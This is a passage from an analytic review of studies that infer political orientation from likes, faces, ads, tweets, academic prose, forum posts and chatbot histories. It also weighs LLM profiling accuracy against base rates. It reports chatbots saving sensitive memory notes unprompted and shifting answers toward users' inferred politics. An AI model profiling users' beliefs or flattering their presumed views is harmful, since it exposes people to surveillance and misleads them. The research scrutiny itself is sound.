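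The samples differ too. The US researchers tested people who had typed a party into their profile, and the Danish researchers tested people who had liked politicians' posts. The German panel also included people who showed little visible interest in politics, so its scores are probably a better guide to how well a search of the general population would work. But its members had agreed to let a company track them, which someone hiding a belief that could endanger them would be unlikely to do.

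### Faces

Faces are harder to hide than page likes. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used profile photos of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. An existing facial recognition system turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression predicted from these whether the person was a self-described liberal or conservative. The AUC was between 0.70 and 0.73, depending on the country and site. In earlier research, people asked to pick the conservative from a pair of faces were right about 55% of the time.

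Age, gender and ethnicity are visible in a photo and correlate with politics, so Kosinski also compared only liberals and conservatives who matched on all three. The AUC fell by about 3.5 percentage points on average, to between 0.65 and 0.71, so demographics explain only a small part of the result. But the test left out about half of the dating site's users, including centrists and people who did not know their political orientation. Those two groups would be the hardest for any method to classify.

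The main criticism is that people choose their own profile photos, so the system may be picking up how they present themselves, such as through pose, expression, make-up or facial hair. Liberals in this sample tended to face the camera more directly and were more likely to look surprised. Head position alone gave an AUC of 0.58 and expression 0.57, while facial hair and glasses had almost no predictive value. All of these cues together reached only 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the full system on the same photos. Face shape may therefore matter, but Kosinski concedes that better measurements of pose, grooming and similar cues might account for the whole effect.

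Cropping a photo around the face does not necessarily solve this. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained a neural network on photos of about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections. They had already cropped the photos and removed the colour, because red and blue stand for left and right in Danish politics. Heat maps of the areas that influenced the network showed that it was still using the men's shirt collars. After the researchers cropped these out too, accuracy was 61% for each gender, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were also related to whether candidates looked happy or neutral, and to how attractive the women were.

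Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, tried to remove these cues before taking the picture. They photographed 591 people, mostly of student age, at a private US university. Participants wore black T-shirts, removed jewellery, make-up and any facial hair, pulled back their hair and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. With age, gender and ethnicity controlled for, the algorithm's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with participants' answers to a political questionnaire, and so accounted for about 5% of the variation in those answers.

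The 2024 paper equates the earlier study's AUC of 0.72 with a correlation of 0.38. By the same conversion, a correlation of 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62. Removing pose and grooming may have caused much of the drop, but the researchers also had far fewer faces to train on, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each factor contributed. When they applied a model trained on the standardised photos to 3,401 politicians in three countries, the correlation was 0.13, or an AUC of about 0.57.

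The paper's abstract reports that human raters did about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. That correlation comes from averaging the judgements of 11 raters per face, on the 145 faces that had enough ratings. A single rater's correlation was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The correlation fell to 0.16 with 12 raters and 0.02 with 13, because fewer faces had that many ratings. Averaging several people's guesses may well help, but 0.21 is the highest of a set of results that varied widely with the number of raters.

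These results suggest that a face carries some information about where someone stands between left and right, but too little to infer much about any one person's politics. None of the face studies tested whether a photo could distinguish a supporter of a government from someone who secretly opposes it.

### Advertisements

Language models need no labelled examples, and they can also use evidence that is hard to put in a table. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could infer people's politics from the ads Facebook had shown them. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 Web Conference.

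Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by political belief in 2022, but its software still shows different ads to different people. Researchers studying these ads worry that an innocent-looking browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could collect them and pass them to a language model. Their data included 435,314 ads that a browser plugin collected from 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023, and the volunteers' answers to a questionnaire.

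Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash profiled users in three steps. It first described each ad. It then used the descriptions from each browsing session to guess the user's characteristics, and summarised its reasons. Finally, it used the summaries from all of a user's sessions to make an overall guess. The options for party preference were Labor, the Liberal–National Coalition, the Greens, another party or none.

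Gemini's final guess was right for 39.9% of users, or 41.6% when the prompt included some background on Australia. Always guessing Labor, the most common answer among the 891 volunteers, would have been right for 37.2%. Gemini beat that by 2.7 percentage points without the background and 4.4 with it, and only the 4.4-point lead is clearly outside the margin of error. The researchers call Gemini's results dramatically better than their baselines, but one of those baselines always guessed the Coalition, the most popular choice nationally, which only 28 of the volunteers (3.1%) preferred.

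Accuracy slightly understates how well the model did. Its macro F1 was 0.24 to 0.26, compared with 0.11 for always guessing Labor, so it could sometimes recognise supporters of other parties. As with the German browsing records, the ads were more useful for predicting demographics than votes. The model got gender right for about three quarters of users, and its age guesses were off by less than one age bracket on average.

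The researchers also gave 100 single sessions to six human annotators and to several newer or larger models. The annotators averaged 25% accuracy on party preference, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 32%. Since the researchers chose the sessions to match the make-up of the whole group, always guessing Labor should have been right about 37% of the time. GPT-5 did no better than its predecessor GPT-4o, which suggests that a handful of ads does not contain much information about party preference. However, all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

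Chen and colleagues estimate that the model was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than the human annotators. The cost may matter more than the accuracy, because someone could profile a very large number of people, although most of the guesses about their politics would be wrong.

### The scores side by side

The last column gives a baseline beside each accuracy figure. For AUC, the baseline is always 0.50.

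| Study | Target and signal | Sample | Ground truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski and colleagues, 2013 | Democrat or Republican, from likes | US Facebook users who named a party | Profile field | AUC 0.85 |
| Kristensen and colleagues, 2017 | One of nine parties, from political likes | 659 Danes who had liked political posts | Survey | 60.9% accuracy (random guess: 11%) |
| Bach and colleagues, 2019 | AfD or Green vote, from browsing and apps | 1,991 German panel members | Survey | AUC 0.58 (AfD), 0.69 (Greens) |
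| Kosinski, 2021 | Liberal or conservative, from profile photos | 1,085,795 people in three countries | Self-description | AUC 0.70 to 0.73 |
| Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023 | Left or right, from campaign photos | About 3,300 Danish candidates | Candidate's party | 61% accuracy (coin toss: 50%) |
| Kosinski and colleagues, 2024 | Liberal–conservative scale, from standardised photos | 591 people at a US university | Questionnaire | Correlation 0.22 |
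| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | One of five party options, from ads | 891 Australian Facebook users | Questionnaire | 39.9 to 41.6% accuracy (always Labor: 37.2%) |

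## Early text classifiers and their failure on ordinary users

Before language models, researchers mostly inferred politics from text by counting words. They collected accounts whose politics they already knew, usually on Twitter (now X), and reduced each one to a list of numbers, such as how often its owner used a particular word or hashtag. An algorithm then used these numbers to separate Democrats from Republicans. The most popular algorithm, the support vector machine, treats each account as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. A new account gets the label of the side it falls on. This works well only if people in each party keep repeating words that the other party uses less. By 2012, published accuracies had reached 95%.

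### Politicians, partisans and "modest" users

Those accuracies came from tests on politicians, people on lists of party supporters and people who stated their politics in their profiles. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) tested whether the accuracies would hold for other users. They reused a classifier that had scored 93% in one of the earlier papers, which Ruths had co-authored. They ran it on three groups of US users, using up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user, collected in May 2012.

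The first group consisted of governors, senators and representatives, whose party is public. The second consisted of people whose profiles named a party or ideology. The researchers read these profiles to remove cases such as "Can't stand liberals!", where the user named a group they opposed.

The third group, whom the researchers called politically modest, named no party and used no partisan hashtags in their profiles but sometimes tweeted about politics. The researchers therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge which party each user supported. Each worker saw at most ten tweets per user, all containing hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally, because choosing tweets with partisan hashtags would have filled the group with people who were easy to classify. Five workers labelled each user as a Republican, a Democrat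 or unknown, and the researchers kept only users whom at least three workers assigned to the same party.

The last column of this table shows how often someone would be right by always naming the larger party in the group.

| Group | Users | Source of label | Accuracy | Always naming the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | Official websites | 91% | 51% |
| Self-declared partisans | 1,837 | Twitter profile | 84% | 53% |
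| Modest users | 262 | Agreement of three in five workers | 68% | 60% |

The classifier beat the constant guess in the last column by 40 percentage points for politicians but by only 8 for modest users, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The paper's abstract gives 65% for the modest users, and its text gives their number as 327, but neither discrepancy with the table matters much.

Modest users were harder to classify partly because they shared little political vocabulary. The hashtag #obamacare was the fifth most common among politicians, the 128th among self-declared partisans and the 4,113th among modest users. The topics of Republicans and Democrats also overlapped by 61% among modest users, compared with 37% among politicians.

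Even the modest users were much easier to classify than most people. The researchers started with 10,000 users who met their criteria, sent 1,500 to the workers and kept about 3% of the original group. They discarded anyone who never used one of the chosen political hashtags and anyone whom the workers could not agree on. The 68% accuracy therefore applies only to people whose politics strangers could guess from ten tweets. If the classifier were right half the time on the other 97%, its accuracy on all 10,000 would be 50.5%, assuming that each of them had a party.

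Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Beyond Binary Labels* that the workers' labels could also be wrong. Random labeling mistakes would make the classifier look less accurate than it was. For example, a classifier that is right about 75% of people would score only 68% if 15% of the labels were randomly wrong. But if the workers and the classifier relied on the same misleading stereotypes, they would make the same mistakes, and the score would be too high. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without asking the users about their politics.

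Cohen and Ruths also trained the classifier on one group and tested it on another. In the text, they report 11% accuracy after training on politicians and testing on modest users, and describe the transfers between groups as far worse than random guessing. But in their table, every transfer scores between 54% and 72%. The 11% is also implausible, because reversing the answers of a two-way classifier that is wrong 89% of the time would make it right 89% of the time.

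The table does not make clear which group was used for training and which for testing, so a classifier trained on politicians and tested on modest users was either 66% or 54% accurate. One trained on self-declared partisans and tested on modest users was either 69% accurate, about the same as one trained on modest users themselves, or 57% accurate, which is worse than always answering "Democrat". On either reading, most classifiers lost accuracy when tested on a different group, but accuracy did not fall to 11%.

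### Asking people instead

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues asked people directly about their politics instead of relying on declarations or guesses. They paid 3,938 Americans $3 each to fill in a survey and share their Twitter handle. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The researchers also downloaded up to 3,200 of each person's latest tweets.

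For comparison, they also collected 13,651 users as earlier researchers might have. They chose four prominent politicians on each side, including Bernie Sanders and Joe Biden on the left and Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio on the right. Each user followed all four politicians on one side and none on the other.

The researchers trained one set of classifiers on 500 clusters of related words, covering all subjects, and another on 234 political terms. The table gives the AUC of each when trained and tested on the same kind of people.

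| People compared | AUC, all subjects | AUC, political terms | Political words as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of one side's politicians | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2.6 to 3.0% |
| Very conservative or very liberal | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.8% |
| Conservative or liberal | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.5 to 0.6% |
| Moderately conservative or moderately liberal | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.4 to 0.5% |

If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.58 means classifying about 56% of people correctly in an evenly split sample. The followers of one side's politicians used over three times as many political words as even the most committed people in the survey. A researcher who tested only on such followers would conclude that Twitter users' politics are very easy to infer.

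The transfers between groups in this study are more informative than those of Cohen and Ruths. A classifier trained on the political terms of moderate conservatives and moderate liberals had an AUC of 0.59 on other moderates but 0.89 on the followers of politicians, a difference due entirely to the people tested. A classifier trained on the followers' political terms reached 0.63 on the moderates, only a slight improvement despite over ten times as much training data from people with much clearer politics. The main obstacle seems to have been that moderates wrote little that a word counter could use, though a method that used context might find more.

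None of these comparisons include people in the exact middle. When the researchers included them and tried to predict each person's position on the seven-point scale, their best method was right for 27.6% of people, compared with 19.6% for always guessing the most common answer. Most of the method's errors were off by one point. The researchers also tried to predict political engagement, measured by how far people placed themselves from the middle. These predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.20, compared with 0.37 for predictions of left or right.

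The analysis leaves out politically disengaged people. The survey let people answer "Apathetic" or "Other" instead of choosing a point on the scale, and the researchers removed the 399 people who did, a tenth of the sample, because they had no clear place between left and right. This was reasonable for their purposes, but a search of the general population would still score these people, and any label of liberal or conservative could be wrong.

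### Economists' articles

The economics profession expects academic economists to keep politics out of their research. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) tested whether economists' articles reveal their politics anyway. They used economists' behaviour as the ground truth instead of asking about their views. They matched the member lists of the American Economic Association to federal records of campaign donations above $200 and to the signatures on 35 petitions, mostly about economic policy.

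The researchers classified economists as left-leaning if they had donated more often to Democrats and signed more left-leaning petitions, and as right-leaning if the reverse was true. If an economist had only one kind of evidence, the researchers used that, and if the two kinds conflicted, they left the economist out. Of the 238 economists with both kinds, 237 leaned the same way on both, and the other had donated equally often to both parties.

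The researchers had labels for 2,471 economists, who had written 20,029 papers. They counted phrases in the papers, trained a classifier on four fifths of the economists and tested it on the rest. They removed from the training data any paper co-written by someone in the test group, because the classifier could otherwise have relied on having already seen that paper when predicting the person's politics.

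The AUC was 0.69, or up to 0.72 when the classifier took account of each paper's field. That is lower than for the survey's most committed partisans but higher than for its moderates. "Child care" and "labor market" predicted a left-leaning economist, while "rent seeking" and "stock returns" predicted a right-leaning one. Many of these phrases reveal an economist's field more than their opinions, but the classifier could also predict politics within fields. About a third of the phrases that were informative in more than one field leaned left in one and right in another. "Transaction cost", for example, leaned right in papers on labour discrimination and left in papers on macroeconomic policy.

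These results suggest that even technical prose written for politically neutral journals contains some information about its author's politics. But all the labelled economists had put their politics on the public record, by signing a petition or making a donation that campaigns had to disclose by law. Economists who keep their views private may choose different subjects or word their papers more carefully.

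Jelveh and colleagues recognise this problem and offer some evidence that their predictions also work for economists who never donate or sign petitions. The predictions agree with answers to a survey of leading economists about policy, but that comparison covers only 39 people, and the researchers already had labels for 20 members of the survey panel. Their left-to-right ranking of journals also closely matches one based on a survey of economists. These results support the predictions on average, but they don't show how often the classifier is right about an individual who has never taken a public side.

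### How people enter the dataset

In the Twitter studies, the choice of people affected accuracy far more than the choice of algorithm. Cohen and Ruths got almost the same accuracies with a second, different algorithm, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points when they moved from politicians to politically modest users. Researchers often choose people who declare their politics because they are easy to label reliably, but someone who wants others to know their politics is also likely to write about it.

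*Classification without (Proper) Representation* (Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens, 2022) compared three ways of identifying Reddit users' politics, using about 574,000 labels. Some users displayed a tag such as "Reagan Republican" beside their name, some declared their politics in a comment ("I only vote Republican"), and others took part in partisan communities. Of the users with tags, 74% were conservative, compared with only 41% of those who declared their politics in comments, so the choice of method changed which side seemed to be the majority.

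The researchers removed explicit declarations from the comments and trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on up to 20 comments per user. When trained on users with tags, it had an AUC of 0.71 on other users with tags but 0.55 on users labelled by community. The best model reached 0.60 across all three groups. Precision did not improve much when the researchers counted only a model's most confident predictions, so taking the top of the list would do little to solve the problem of rare targets. Lee and colleagues used newer language models in their 2026 experiments, but they labelled Reddit users by their positive scores in partisan communities, so their results also describe people who had taken part in partisan discussion.

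Classifiers of individual texts have a similar weakness. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) tested publicly available models on 12 datasets of news articles, tweets and other political writing. One model was trained to tell liberal from conservative statements written by GPT-4. Its F1 was 0.99 on that dataset and 0.81 on another set of GPT-4's statements, but only 0.43 to 0.58 on the ten sets from other sources, where random guessing would score about 0.5.

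Newer models still need good labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the handles of 1,384 X users who had reported their politics in a 2018 survey. The models had to look up each account and decide whether its owner was liberal, moderate or conservative. They inferred politics less accurately than age, gender or social class, and o3 was right less than half the time. Always answering "moderate" might have scored higher than either model, because the researchers counted everyone except the "strongly" liberal and "strongly" conservative as moderate. They compared o3's accuracy with random guessing among the three options.

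A classifier of dissidents' posts would have the same problem as the NSA's search for couriers, because the people easiest to label are those who have already spoken out, gone into exile or been arrested.

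## Experiments with language models on everyday posts

Lee and colleagues tested language models on ordinary forum posts, without the labelled accounts that the Twitter classifiers had to learn from. Their study, published in March 2026, is probably the most thorough test so far of whether a model can infer people's party from posts about religion, cars or television. They conclude that models can "reliably infer hidden political alignment", but "hidden" is an overstatement. The researchers could check the guesses only because these users had shown their side in public. The users' views were at most unstated in the text the model saw, and nothing suggests that the users were trying to conceal them.

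### Two groups of partisans

The first group came from Debate.org, a website where two people argued for and against a proposition over several rounds. The researchers used 3,511 debaters who had named a party on the site, 1,776 of them Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. They joined everything a user wrote in one debate into a single text, which gave them 22,265 texts from 2007 to 2018. Whoever started a debate had to put it in one of 23 categories. The researchers treated the "Politics" category as political and the other 22 as general.

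Reddit profiles have no field for a party, so the second group came from two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. In September 2024, the researchers collected comments on each forum's most popular posts of the past month. They dropped users whose comments there had received more downvotes than upvotes on average, then randomly picked 1,000 of the remaining users from each forum. They gathered up to 100 recent comments by each user from across Reddit, left out the two source forums, and combined each user's comments in each forum into one text. GPT-4o used the forums' descriptions to sort them into the same 23 categories. The final dataset had 1,992 users and 45,960 texts.

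The length of those texts is unclear. The researchers report that they dropped comments of fewer than ten tokens (words or parts of words), but also that 89% of comments had five tokens or fewer. These statements can't both be true, because too few comments would have been left to make 45,960 texts.

The experiments used two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download. Given one text at a time, the model had to choose whether the author's position aligned more with the Republican or the Democratic Party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It could not answer "neither" or "can't tell".

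### Combining a user's texts

Given a single text, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama had 0.619 and 0.534. Guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4o did little better than guessing on texts with a confidence score of 1, but its macro F1 was above 0.8 on those with a score of 5.

The researchers tried three ways to combine these guesses about texts into one guess about their author. Suppose GPT-4o labels three of someone's texts Democratic, with confidence scores of 1, 1 and 2, and two Republican, each with a score of 4. A majority vote labels the person a Democrat, three to two. The confidence-weighted average counts Democratic as 0 and Republican as 1, and weights each guess by its confidence. The result is 8/12, or 0.67, which rounds to Republican. The maximum-confidence method takes a majority vote among only the texts with the highest score. Here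 those are the two texts with a 4, so the result is also Republican.

Maximum confidence did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and type of text. The table gives GPT-4o's macro F1 scores, and the scores for users are from that method.

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Single texts, all topics | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| Users, from general texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
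| Users, from political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.799. Because the parties were almost equal in size, this means it correctly inferred the party of about four in five Reddit users, without seeing anything they had posted in a political forum. If it was about equally accurate for both parties, its likelihood ratio was about 4. This is the same ratio as for the classifier that was right about 0.4% of the people it flagged when one person in a thousand had the trait.

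GPT-4o did well on Reddit by relying on very little of what people wrote. Users had an average of 21 general texts each, and the maximum-confidence method used an average of 2.4 of them, choosing those where the author's politics seemed plainest. This is still worrying for privacy, because a person needs to reveal their politics only once or twice. But it does not mean that a typical comment about gardening or video games reveals a party. GPT-4o scored 0.606 on single general texts from Reddit.

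These results also show that texts by the same author overlap considerably as evidence. In a version of the Reddit test with stricter rules about political content, GPT-4o scored 0.578 on single general texts and 0.613 when it took a majority vote for each user. If texts by the same author were independent, a majority vote over just 11 of them would be right about 70% of the time. Finding the few informative texts helped much more than combining many weak guesses. Llama's majority vote in that test scored 0.502, no better than guessing, but the texts it was most confident about gave 0.745.

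### Trained classifiers and human readers

The researchers also trained older kinds of classifier on the same data, using either word counts or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They split the data into fifths and tested on each fifth after training on the other four. The table shows the macro F1 for classifying users from their general texts.

| Method | Debate.org | Reddit |
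|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, maximum confidence | 0.649 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4o, majority vote | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maximum confidence | 0.617 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, majority vote | 0.612 | 0.529 |
| Best trained classifier, majority vote | 0.599 | 0.619 |

GPT-4o scores lower here than in the earlier table, most noticeably on Reddit, probably because the researchers split the data by text and not by user. That would leave about a fifth of each person's texts in any one test. The trained classifiers would then have seen other texts by the same people during training, an advantage GPT-4o did not have. The 0.599 may also be too high. Both the score and its margin of error are identical to that classifier's result for single texts, so someone may have copied them into the wrong row. The next-best score is 0.577.

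The researchers used confidence scores only for the language models. They say the trained classifiers do not produce any, but several do, including logistic regression and naive Bayes, which both work by estimating a probability. When predictions are combined by majority vote for every method, GPT-4o's lead on Reddit shrinks from 0.070 to 0.023. On single general texts from Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.619 and logistic regression on word counts scored 0.612, a difference that the researchers do not consider significant. Language models have improved the ease of this inference more than its accuracy, since GPT-4o matched or beat these classifiers without seeing any labelled examples.

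Five of the study's authors read 50 comments from r/Conservative and r/democrats, each with the title of the post it replied to, and judged which side the commenter was on. Their mean accuracy was 0.85, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. These scores are not comparable with GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o was not supposed to see any comments from those two forums. The exercise checked whether well-received comments in a partisan forum come from supporters of that party, and the results suggest that they mostly do. It did not test how well a person could guess someone's party from comments about cars, so the study has no human baseline for its main result.

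### Topics and words

The topic of a text strongly affected how well the models inferred its writer's politics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from users' debates about religion alone, almost as high as the 0.750 for politics. It scored 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health, but much lower for sports, music, fashion and films. GPT-4o and Llama did well and badly on roughly the same topics. The ranking of topics was also similar on the two websites, with a correlation of 0.67 for GPT-4o, which suggests that it depends more on the topics themselves than on the model or community.

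Lee and colleagues offer two explanations, and both have some support. On Debate.org, scores were higher for topics whose texts were closer in meaning to political texts (a correlation of 0.57) and for topics that shared more users with the politics category (0.63). The two explanations are hard to separate because people who argue about politics also use political vocabulary when they argue about other subjects. If the second explanation matters, part of what GPT-4o detects in a debate about science is that the author often debates politics, so it would have less evidence about someone who never does.

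For the word analysis, the researchers scored each word by the average confidence of the texts that contained it. In texts about cars, "car" scored low and "Tesla" high. In texts about health, "foods" scored low and "abortion" high, and in texts about music, "Taylor Swift" scored high. GPT-4o classified texts with high-scoring words most accurately.

Some of these words were much more common on one side. Democrats, for example, wrote more often about Taylor Swift and about Rivian, a maker of electric trucks. But Republicans and Democrats used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so counting these words would not have told the two parties apart. GPT-4o must have used what people wrote around these words.

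This analysis can't show that any particular word changed a guess. For example, a comment that mentions Taylor Swift may also mention her endorsement of a candidate, so the analysis could attribute the endorsement's effect to her name. Researchers could test this directly by deleting or replacing one word at a time and asking the model again.

### Political content in the "general" texts

Many of the general texts from Reddit were probably about politics, which makes a high score on them less meaningful. GPT-4o had sorted whole forums based on their descriptions, and it put r/climateskeptics under science, r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy and r/FOXNEWS under news, rather than under "Politics". The researchers also collected the comments about two months before a US presidential election, when people were probably bringing up politics in many kinds of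 forums.

The researchers anticipated this objection. They trained classifiers on texts from half of the users to tell the politics category from all others. They then applied the best classifier to the other half of the users and removed every general text that it classed as political. GPT-4o's score for users fell from 0.685 to 0.670 on Debate.org and from 0.799 to 0.722 on Reddit. The scores before and after come from different sets of users, so the comparison is rough. If the scores are taken at face value, about a quarter of GPT-4o's advantage over guessing on Reddit came from texts that a simple filter could recognise as political.

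The true share may be higher. The Reddit filter was weak, with a macro F1 of 0.67, and it was trained on labels that classed r/climateskeptics as non-political. It will have let some political comments through, though it will also have removed some non-political ones. The researchers also don't describe removing outright declarations such as "as a lifelong Republican", which can appear under any topic. Even so, 0.722 is well above 0.5, and on Debate.org, where the filter worked better, applying it changed the results little. It seems safe to say that GPT-4o can often infer these users' party from texts that are not openly political. It is less certain how often it can do so from texts with no political content at all.

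The researchers state that they excluded r/Conservative, but it comes first in their list of the most common political forums in the dataset. If its comments stayed in, the Reddit score of 0.829 for political texts is too high, but the score for general texts would not change.

### How far the result reaches

A few very active debaters might have dominated the Debate.org results, so the researchers repeated the comparison with at most ten texts per person, and GPT-4o's scores hardly changed. The results also changed little when the researchers required a Reddit user's comments to have been better received in the partisan forum.

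The researchers acknowledge several limits. The most important is that everyone in the study had either named a party or taken part in a partisan forum and been welcome there. Cohen and Ruths's classifier did much worse on people who only sometimes tweeted about politics, and the new study does not show that language models avoid this problem. All the texts are in English and concern US politics, where most voters support one of two parties and many consumer tastes have become associated with a party.

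The researchers also cannot rule out that the models had trained on some of the test material. This is more likely for Debate.org, because that dataset, including users' parties, was on a public web page when the researchers downloaded it in March 2023, more than a year before either model came out. For Reddit, they used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and collected recent comments in September or later, so most of a frequent commenter's 100 latest comments would be newer than the model. GPT-4o did better on Reddit than on Debate.org, so recall of the test material probably does not explain much of its success.

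The study forces a choice between two parties and does not address the tenth of US adults who lean toward neither, for whom both answers are wrong. The model might give these people low confidence scores, and an operator could then filter them out. But it might also give a high score to one who complains loudly about taxes. Adding a few hundred such people to the test would show how the model scores them.

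### Survey answers and several parties

A model's accuracy on openly political text is weak evidence of how well it can infer beliefs from everyday posts. Before using Llama 3.3 70B to place Facebook posts between left and right, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tested it on statements whose leaning was already known. The model correctly labelled 98% of one set of left- and right-leaning statements and 84.5% of another set, which came from a survey of Harris and Trump supporters. Those statements took a side on political issues, unlike an everyday comment about a truck.

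Some evidence also suggests that models use partly different internal patterns to recognise slanted text and to predict votes. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) found patterns inside models that tracked the left–right scores of US legislators, then strengthened or weakened those patterns. They carried over well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating how people would vote.

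The best labels come from asking people about their politics. In the survey-based test by Alizadeh and colleagues, GPT-4o put 59% of the X users in the correct one of three groups, while the newer reasoning model o3 did so for 42%. The lower score does not necessarily mean o3 is worse at inferring political views, because the test counted mild liberals and conservatives as moderates, so a model that correctly noticed a mild leaning would be marked wrong.

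Small changes to the prompt also changed the scores a great deal. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 34% to 59% across six versions of the prompt. Replacing the username with a link to the profile, with no other changes, lowered accuracy from 59% to 34%. The researchers chose which version to report after comparing all six on the same users, so 59% is probably a little optimistic. GPT-4o was also significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals and moderates, which an overall score doesn't show.

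In a separate test with invented accounts, the models guessed the politics of suspended users even though only a name and a picture were visible. A model that always answers will label anyone, even without evidence.

Models can also rely heavily on names when they have text to read. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), GPT-4o judged the ideology of news articles and YouTube videos with 50% to 69% accuracy. The outlet's name was by itself a strong clue to an article's ideology. Channel names helped less with videos because many of the channels were obscure. A username in a prompt could be a similar clue if it belongs to someone well known. Lee and colleagues included only the text in their prompts, so their study is the better test of inference about strangers.

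Political beliefs are harder to infer in countries with several parties, and the 2026 studies of these countries mostly concern politicians. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared a model's estimates of Swiss MPs' political positions with their voting records. The model placed Social Democrats further to the right than their votes did, and it was worse at distinguishing between members of that party than between members of other parties. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) uses posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Politicians are the easiest people to classify, so errors within a party could well be larger for ordinary voters.

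### Private conversations with a chatbot

People write differently to a chatbot than to an audience, often because they want help with something like an essay, a rash or a budget. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of such conversations from 38 students at 11 US colleges. The students used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers recruited students with a mix of political views, of whom 17 were liberal or very liberal, 10 were moderate and 11 were conservative or very conservative.

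Afterwards, GPT-4.1 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each read a student's whole history and wrote a paragraph with their best guess at the student's views on US politics. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guess at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. The remaining cases include some where the model declined to guess. Both models declined far more often for politics than for personality, probably because most of the conversations had little to do with politics.

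These percentages are not comparable with the scores from Reddit, because a paragraph can be vague and people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves. A fairer test would also have had each student rate a paragraph about someone else, to see how often they called it accurate. With only 38 students, the 71% has a margin of error of about 14 points. But the students were not chosen for being vocal about politics and were writing in private, so their text is closer to everyday writing than posts from partisan forums are.

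A chatbot's provider may not need to infer much, because the chatbot may already have saved notes about its users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved from conversations with 80 users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. About 7% contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, a category that includes political opinions, religion and health. Health data was the most common. The study did not test whether anyone could infer a user's politics from the notes, but a government that obtained them would have a summary of the user to start from.

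### Chatbots that adapt to a user's politics

A chatbot might also use a guess about someone's politics without stating it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for this. They invented a Republican and a Democratic user and gave each views on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. ChatGPT received these views either as custom instructions, which apply to every conversation, or through its memory. A third user had no stated views. They asked ChatGPT eight questions as each user, such as "What are 3 things we can do to improve America?"

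Some answers differed in ways that fit the two parties. With the Republican's custom instructions, ChatGPT proposed finishing physical barriers at the border, although none of the four views concerned immigration. With the Democrat's instructions, it proposed automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy. Answers to requests for recent news and scientific developments showed no clear pattern.

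This study measures changes in responses rather than accuracy, because the invented users had no real opinions on immigration for ChatGPT to get right or wrong. The four views that ChatGPT started from were openly political, so the experiment shows that it could extend a few stated positions into a fuller political profile, but not that it could detect those positions in someone's questions about cooking.

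Chance may also account for some of the differences, because the researchers asked most of the questions only once per version. They measured how similar two answers were by the share of distinct words that appeared in both. By this crude measure, the Republican's answers with memory and with custom instructions were about as similar to each other (an average overlap of 0.23) as the Republican's answers were to the Democrat's (0.24).

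Jain and colleagues provide better evidence, because their users were real and could say what they believed. Each student rated explanations of ten policy topics, written with and without access to their conversations. Access alone did not bring the explanations significantly closer to the student's views. They did move closer when the model had guessed those views correctly, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale compared with cases where it had declined to guess. Experiments with invented users can't measure how the accuracy of the inference affects the answers.

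### Newer models

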